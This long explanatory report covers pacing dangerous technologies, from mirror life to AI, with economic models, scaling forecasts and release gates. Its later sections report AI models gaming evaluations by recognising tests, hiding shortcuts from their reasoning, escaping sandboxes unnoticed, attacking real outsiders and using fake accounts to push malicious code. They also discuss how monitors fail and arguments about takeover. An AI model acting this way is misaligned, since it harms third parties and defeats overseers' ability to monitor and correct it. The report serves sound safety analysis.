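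Official opinion has moved towards stopping early. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation, a large private funder of science, won't fund research that leads to one. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, calls for "red lines" well before mirror cells become feasible. Ireland (2026), writing in July in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, knew of no group trying to build one, and Glickstein (2026), writing in November in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thought it might be possible in 10 to 30 years. Stopping now would therefore require few people to give up work in progress.

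### Which experiments have a safe first stage?

The table separates the small and large versions of an experiment where they differ.

| Experiment | Containment | Reversibility | What it reveals about the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low first dose of a drug | Good: only volunteers are at risk | The trial can stop, but an injury may be permanent | A lot, if harm is quick and common |
| Self-limiting mosquitoes | Partial | Good: the gene dies out | Survival and mating, but not unlimited spread |
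| Self-spreading gene drive | Good in cages, poor outside | Doubtful after release | Cages show whether it spreads, but not its ecological effects |
| Kilograms of reflective particles | Poor, but the amount is trivial | Good | Chemistry and particle growth in clean air, but not the climate response |
| Enough particles to cool the Earth | None | Particles fall within a year or two, but lost harvests don't return | The climate response, after about a decade |
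| First mirror bacterium | Unreliable | None once others know the method | Little about tougher strains |

Making a stage smaller helps most in the first row, where a lower dose of the drug does less harm but can still have a measurable effect. It helps least with a self-spreading drive or a mirror bacterium, because both can multiply from a small start. For those, researchers have to rely on cages, separate molecules and models for as long as they can, and the decision to go further will rest partly on predictions that no safe experiment has checked.

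## Economic models of how fast to advance a dangerous technology

Society can't always find a safe first experiment, but it can usually choose how quickly to go ahead. Since 2023 economists have built several models of that choice, mostly with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. In some, the best policy is to wait for decades, while in others it is to adopt the technology at once. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about how people discover the danger.

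### When time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how productive the technology has become. Some sectors can then switch back to the old technology, but others cannot.

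In this model, society learns about the danger just by waiting, however many sectors use the technology. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to 8 percent, and after 40 years it falls to 3 percent.

A sector should switch once its yearly gain from the new technology exceeds

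μλη × (what it would lose by being stuck).

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. As μ falls, more sectors pass the test, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption is therefore gradual and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the damage is one to five times a sector's output, half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

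| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector should switch | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of sectors should have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors should have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

A faster-growing technology should get its first users earlier but take longer to spread. Its potential damage also grows faster, and more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years matters less by comparison.

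The slow start depends partly on the assumption that both technologies are equally productive in year 0, so waiting early on sacrifices almost no productivity. If the new technology were already 50 percent more productive, about 12 percent of sectors should adopt it immediately in the slower-growing case. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress how uncertain all these parameters are.

Private firms will adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore would correct this, but a government would need to know a great deal to set the tax. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

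### When use reveals the danger

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replies that society may discover some harms only by using the technology. In the paper's two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology by then.

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each period, but has a 35 percent chance of also doing damage of 3 in each period. On average it loses 0.05 per period, so a society that couldn't learn more about it should reject it. The table gives the best first-period choice for a society that can learn, with the total expected value in brackets. The calculations assume no discounting and a laboratory test that is always right.

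| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using the technology | Adopt everywhere (0.60) | Adopt in 46% of the economy (0.10) |
| From a laboratory test that takes one period | Wait (0.65) | Wait (0.65) |

If adoption is reversible, using the technology everywhere produces a loss of 0.05 in the first period and reveals whether it is safe. There is then a 65 percent chance of a further benefit of 1. If adoption is permanent, society can't undo a bad result, but a partial trial is still worth more than doing nothing. If a laboratory test is available, there is no reason to run a trial.

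If adoption can't be reversed, even a society that is optimistic about the technology has reason to adopt it more slowly. With a 25 percent chance of harm, a society that couldn't learn from use would adopt the technology everywhere. If it could learn from use but couldn't reverse adoption, it should start with 75 percent of the economy.

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about facts, and those facts differ from one harm to another. Laboratory tests may show that a product is toxic, but Gans doubts that they can show how people will behave once everyone has a new social media algorithm, for example. Gans mainly has in mind harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. The argument for learning from use weakens quickly as the damage grows, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to apply what was learned. In the example, damage of 5 instead of 3 would make the technology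 not worth trying even if adoption were reversible.

### An adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. It learns by doing, since each increase in scale brings information, and by waiting at a fixed scale. The regulator knows no more than the firm, and doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

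Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator determines the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and forbids anything higher. The firm pays no tax for staying below the cap. Good news lets the regulator raise the cap for the next period, and bad news can leave it unchanged.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy is robust: no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows it to have. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, society gets the same result as under the regulator's own plan. If the firm knows more, it may choose to go slower than the cap, which can only help society.

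It helps because the firm is less cautious than society. Suppose a safe technology is worth 1 to both, while a dangerous one costs society 2 and the firm 1. Society would want to stop if the chance of danger were above one in three, but the firm would stop only if it were above one in two, so whenever the firm stops, society would also want it to stop.

The speed limit is also time-consistent. Whatever the firm has done so far, the regulator can't switch to another policy that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Without this property, a firm might push ahead to get the regulator to change the rules. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust policy that is time-consistent.

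The proof assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's level and enforce a hard cap on it. For AI, that would mean measuring the capabilities of unreleased systems. The model also has only one firm, so no competitor can overtake it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Proposals to pace AI

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that democracies must move fast, though carefully, to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. By September he was arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He said AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer.

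In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that developers and governments can change the odds of an AI disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves this out, since waiting in their model reveals the danger but doesn't reduce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a dangerous technology that may become safe with time, and find that a suitably adjusted speed limit is still the best policy.

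Amodei was not the first in the industry to call for this. In July, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In August a forecasting group responded with AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for the government:

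- stop companies from improving their most capable models for a time;
- make companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on published safety research;
- let companies use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research;
- cap the risk that each company may run, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

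The AI Futures Project thinks the risk cap would be the best option if the government ran it well, but also the easiest to get wrong. It admits that a 1 percent risk per month is enormous by aviation standards, since the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

### Does going slower make AI safer?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines these proposals by separating two kinds of danger. State hazard builds up with the time spent operating a system of a given capability. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable system, whatever the speed of the move. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly separate risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan,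 2026), they found that faster development can lower the total risk when standing still isn't safe.

Suppose an AI system has to pass through ten levels. Each step up adds 1 point of hazard, and each month at a level adds 0.5. A company that spends one month at each level faces a total hazard of 15 points, and one that spends three months at each level faces 25, so slowing down only increases the hazard. But if each month of safety research removed 8.3 percent of all later hazard, the totals would be 10.5 and 9.6, and the slower company would be slightly safer.

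Gan's full formula for the monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S),

where F is the system's capability, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Gan assumes that what researchers learn from today's systems will protect later ones as well.

### Learning first and developing afterwards

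Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible loss of control. A regulator wants to promise that the total hazard will never exceed 4.9 percent a month. To keep a rival from overtaking, it also wants to promise that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late.

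Under the best-performing rule, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first year. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow its original AI development schedule, one year late, using 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent. The rest goes to safety research. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

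Customers would get no service for the first 30 months. The loss over five years looks small only because most of the value comes later, when the systems are much better. Gan also doesn't reduce the value of full-speed services to allow for the 75 percent chance that a catastrophe ends them, which overstates the loss from the rule.

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. Without any protection, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. At Gan's estimate of productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the computing power, so all of them take about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates, 30 months is too short even if the company does nothing else.

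| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out (Gan's estimate = 1) | Can it promise both limits? | Five-year services lost | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

The last row shows a cheaper version of the rule, in which the learning phase lasts 7.5 months and customers keep some service afterwards. If research were as productive as Gan estimates, the more expensive version would cut the risk to 2 percent.

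Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. The 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the three leading companies and the one year a rival would need to catch up all come from the AI Futures Project, which offered its figures "for the sake of example". The group also guessed that a risk cap would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan assumed that a one-year pause would have the same effect, and calculated that a month of ordinary safety research therefore removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. That figure restates a judgment about policy as a monthly rate. Gan also made other assumptions, such as an equal split between state and step hazard.

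Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. Gan cites one of 25 percent by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk doesn't change the productivity needed, because Gan lowers the hazard limit in proportion, but the same sacrifice then prevents less harm. The assumption that knowledge carries over matters more. If half of that knowledge became useless as systems advanced, the regulator could no longer rely on this rule even at Gan's estimate of productivity.

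### Early or late?

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable systems can help with safety research. In Gan's scenario, however, pausing early is usually better. A weak system is fairly safe to keep running while researchers work, and their findings make all later development safer. A one-year pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. A pause that begins after about month 17 of the 18 raises the risk, because the company is then holding a dangerous system and little development remains for the research to make safer.

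The AI Futures Project could still be partly right. If safety research became three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge went out of date, the best time to pause would be month 9. Even then, pausing at month 9 rather than at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by only about 3 percentage points.

### Objections to delay

A country that slows its own companies may let a rival take the lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a rival that is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less to copy. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about China. But a rule that makes the leader safer can make the world more dangerous. In Gan's example, a risk cap does this because it slows the leader most near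 the end, when the rival can catch up and have a highly capable system too.

An agreement between the two countries would avoid this problem, but it gets harder to maintain because computing power keeps growing during a pause. A country that cheated could then advance faster, and the other would have less time to respond. In Gan's example, both sides have reason to cooperate for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it prevents cooperation from starting. These durations depend on assumed values for each country, but any long pause would face the same difficulty.

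Delay can also add danger when there is no rival. In Gan's scenario, the rule that reserves computing power for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because companies would operate each dangerous system for longer. A pause can also leave companies with a stock of unused computing power, leading to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. That jump doesn't add danger in Gan's model, where step hazard is the same at any speed, but it could if faster progress made each step more dangerous.

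Sceptics can also point to experience. In 2023 many public figures called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge this call premature in hindsight, because later systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. This supports Gans's view that people can learn from using a technology. The lack of significant harm is weaker evidence that the risk was low, because risky decisions can also turn out well.

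Waiting also harms people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A percentage of lost services doesn't capture deaths like that, and neither does the discounting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which makes a few years' delay look like a small loss.

Some of the benefits of delay may be available without it. In the paper on allocating computing power, Gan finds that moving more of it from customers to safety research early on could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. If the starting risk were 25 percent, it would fall to 14 percent. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate competently later. This keeps the option to stop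 with little sacrifice, provided that governments can recognise the danger and act in time.

Even people who want to slow down disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the winning company proposes it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also says that no single company should decide the pace. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm has the least reason for caution, which is a reason not to let it set the limit, though it does no harm by choosing to go slower than the limit.

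## What a smaller AI system reveals about a larger one

Anyone who sets the pace of AI development has to judge each new system partly from the ones before it. AI companies already work in stages, training a model, testing it, and then deciding whether to pay for a larger or better one. They can use small models to forecast fairly accurately how well a large one will predict text. They are worse at forecasting which tasks it will be able to do, and nobody has a reliable way to forecast whether it will behave safely.

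### Predicting the loss

A large language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first phase, pretraining, a company runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the company rewards the model for good answers and successful work, such as code that runs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

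The pretraining loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Around 2020 researchers found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. This regularity is a scaling law, and its simplest form is

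L(C) = E + kC^(−b).

C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute a company used, because text is partly unpredictable. The company estimates E, k and b from small runs.

Suppose three small models are trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations, and their losses are 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The first tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 0.20, and the second cut it by 0.16, or 80 percent as much. If every further tenfold increase brings 80 percent of the previous cut, the total reduction from 2.70 will approach 1.00, so E is 1.70. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations should then have a loss of 1.70 + 0.8⁵ = 2.03. The three small runs together use about 1/900 as much compute as the large one.

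Small errors in the measured losses grow in such a forecast. If the third loss had been 2.35, an error of 0.01, the same calculation would give an E of 1.90 and a forecast of 2.09, an error of 0.06. Using more runs, and larger ones, reduces the problem. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

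The formula also assumes that a company's methods help equally at every size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. For the models in the example above, that method would lower the smallest model's loss from 2.70 to 2.69, which a company might dismiss as noise, but the large model's from 2.03 to 1.99.

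### Why particular skills are harder to predict

A funder deciding whether to go on cares less about loss than about what the next model could do. Companies measure this with capability evaluations, which test particular skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices act out the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, to measure how much the model helps.

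Scores on such tests can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes the job about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it finishes 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent of the time. An evaluator who recorded only finished jobs would score the first model near zero, although it does most steps correctly.

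Scores also flatten at the top, so near either end of the scale a large improvement in the model barely changes the score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25 percent, Understanding AI lists scores of 32.4 percent for GPT-2, 43.9 for GPT-3, 86.4 for GPT-4 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93.

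In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six ways to predict the scores of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Some methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human votes, and converted that into a score. For a software repair test, the researchers forecast that by the start of 2026 an ordinary agent would succeed 54 percent of the time and the best agents 87 percent. The best published score at that time was about 81 percent.

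The gap between the two forecasts, 54 and 87, matters as much as their accuracy. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary of the study, explains that the lower forecast is for agents whose developers haven't optimised the tools and instructions around the model. An evaluator who puts little effort into optimising these can therefore badly underrate a model, and users may later discover abilities that the evaluation missed.

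### How large is a step?

Building larger systems in small steps reduces danger only if each step is small enough that warnings from the smaller system still apply to the larger one, so a company needs some way to measure the steps. Compute is easy to count, but Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were more capable than any before them. Equal increases in compute therefore do not produce equal increases in capability. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

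Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross them only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives figures reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

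| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but the third-highest score. A regulator who barred models with a loss below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the higher-scoring o3.

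*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a method that places models and tests on one scale, so it can score a model from only some of the tests. This allows comparisons between models released years apart, but a single number can hide a large gain in one dangerous skill.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) favours a limit on loss as one measure among several, but warns that companies could game it. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. The authors also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

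Loss can still show when the pace has changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A company that reviewed its models every six months would have seen loss drop by 0.011 between reviews at the earlier rate and would now see it drop by 0.078. To keep the drop at 0.011, it would have to review its models about every 26 days.

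### Was Claude Mythos Preview foreseen?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, offers a test of this kind of forecasting. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the capability scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which put the model about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1 point above the line, within the normal variation.

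So extrapolating the trend would not have predicted the jump, but the trend line was fitted to only eight models and used only their dates. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new, larger class of models, and someone who knew its size and had losses from smaller runs might have expected a good part of the gain. Anthropic credited the work of its human researchers but gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell how surprised the company was. A forecast written before training and published afterwards would show this. Even a correct forecast of the overall score would not have shown how good the model would be at hacking, which is what alarmed people.

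A trend for the whole industry can also mislead by hiding when each company sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that this was a jump in OpenAI's pace, and that Anthropic's pace doubled separately in late 2025. If a company can speed up suddenly when it masters a method its rival already has, its past pace is a poor guide to its next step.

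### Tests that a model recognises

A model's behavior in a test is evidence about its behavior elsewhere only if it would act the same way in both. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the properties evaluators rely on are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

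Safety tests can be much less informative if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is unsafe, meaning that it misbehaves in one case in ten when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. Evaluators run 100 cases and see no misbehavior. If the model never suspected a test, it is almost certainly safe. But if it suspected a test in 96 of the cases, only four were informative, and an unsafe model would behave well in all four about 66 percent of the time. The chance that the model is unsafe then falls only from 20 to 14 percent. At that rate, the evaluators would need about 2,500 cases to get 100 informative ones.

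This is close to the worst case, since a model can consider that it is in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic tried to measure the effect by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to influence a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

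Believing that a situation is fake can make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it thinks the situation is fake.

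Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized that they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but it may not if the models recognized the test.

### Training that hides the evidence

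Evaluators can also read what a model writes while it works through a problem. This reasoning can reveal a bad plan before the model acts on it, but training can make it less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

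An evaluator who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have reported a large improvement just as the count was becoming less reliable. If a company corrects each model until its reasoning looks clean, it may select for models that leave evidence of shortcuts out of their reasoning, and then treat the clean record as a reason to go on to the next stage. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

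More capable models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. Mythos 5.2 escaped a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach, without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models.

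That was the weakest sandbox AISI tried, and the monitor saw only the model's actions. Mythos 5.2 also refused to try in 64 percent of cases, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all cases. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a company that had tested its monitor on the earlier models would have overestimated how well it would work on Mythos 5.2. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected.

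### Does safety carry over?

Some reasons for thinking a model is safe stop applying as models improve. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The reviewers, from the evaluation group METR, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Those limits are a good reason to keep using those models, but they don't show that the next ones will be safe.

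Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest claim against relying on earlier stages in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the first AI able to seize control will differ in kind from every system tested before it. In their view, a weaker system has no real opportunity to take over, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do with one. A more capable system also has options that the tests never covered, and if the safety methods fail at that point, nobody will be able to correct them.

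Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models such a system mathematically. Harm stays at zero while some quantity, such as compute, is below a critical value, and then jumps. Someone who measured harm only below that value would record zero every time. The model uses no data from AI systems, so it shows that the pattern is possible, but not whether AI follows it.

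Defenders of iterative development, in which developers build and release somewhat better systems and fix what goes wrong, expect problems to appear first in weaker forms. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that people can learn a great deal from earlier experiments and failures. They disagree about how much of that learning will still apply to the critical attempt.

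Models have already concealed shortcuts, escaped sandboxes and attacked outsiders while far too weak to take control of anything, as Christiano's side would expect. But the tests that revealed these problems are becoming less reliable as models improve, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares.

The case for iterative development would be stronger if researchers could use smaller models to forecast correctly how often a larger one will misbehave in a specified way. It would also be stronger if a fix developed on a weak model kept working on much stronger ones without adjustment, and if models behaved the same when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested. Serious misbehaviour with no milder version in earlier models would support Yudkowsky and Soares, as would fixes that stop working after a jump in ability, or a model that behaves well except when it sees a realistic chance to escape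 control. Researchers could test for this last behaviour by staging such a chance for a system too weak to exploit it, much as the sealed cell reproduced T2's runaway with a few grams of material, but the system would have to believe the chance was real.

Suppose a safety method has carried over from a smaller AI system to a larger one ten times in a row, and nothing else is known about it. If the steps are alike, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it will carry over at the next step at 11 in 12. A 1 in 12 chance of failure is far too high when the failure would be permanent, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the critical step is like the other ten. To justify taking that step, a company would need to understand why the method works, in addition to having a record of success.

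## Gates between training, internal use and release of AI systems

A company building a more capable AI system trains the model, tests it, lets its own staff use it, gives it to a few outsiders and then offers it to everyone. It can put a gate, or review, before each stage and decide there whether to stop. The later stages expose more people to a mistake, but the danger starts with training, because a model that can use tools may do damage before its developers finish building it.

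### What each stage reveals and risks

| Stage | What the company learns | Harm already possible | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether the model improves, and what habits it acquires | The model reaches outside systems if isolation fails | It can delete the model, but not repair damage outside |
| Internal testing | What the model can do, and how it acts in staged situations | The same, sometimes with safeguards switched off for the test | The same |
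| Staff use | How it behaves in long, real tasks | Leaked secrets, damaged code | Access can end at once, but a leak is permanent |
| Limited access | What skilled outsiders can do with it | Misuse by a partner or through a stolen account | Mostly, while partners are few |
| General release | Rare failures and deliberate misuse | Misuse by anyone | Only if the company hosts the model |

The last row depends on who holds the weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Users of a hosted model send requests to the company's computers, so the company can ban an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The company can take down the download page but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Outside researchers can study published weights more closely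 than a hosted model, but the company can apply their findings only to its next model.

Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo everything. Any attack program the model has already written will still work, and a rival may have copied some of the model's skills by training another model on its answers. Thieves who steal the weights control their copy as fully as people who download published weights, so even a company that never publishes its weights can lose the ability to withdraw a model.

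### What would stop a model, and who decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review each time before the model moves to the next stage.

OpenAI uses different protections at each stage. During research it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it isolates and monitors the model. Staff use removes much of the isolation. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report and the fullest account of OpenAI's document, explains that the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI therefore tests whether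 the model tries to get around security restrictions, and reruns records of real programming work to see how it tends to behave. Before general release it runs more tests and reviews the alerts from staff use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now revising, sets out the results that would block a release. If a model reaches a "High" level of a dangerous ability, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If the model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

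These levels are conditions for continuing, and a model can meet them. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and EconoTimes lists both as Critical.

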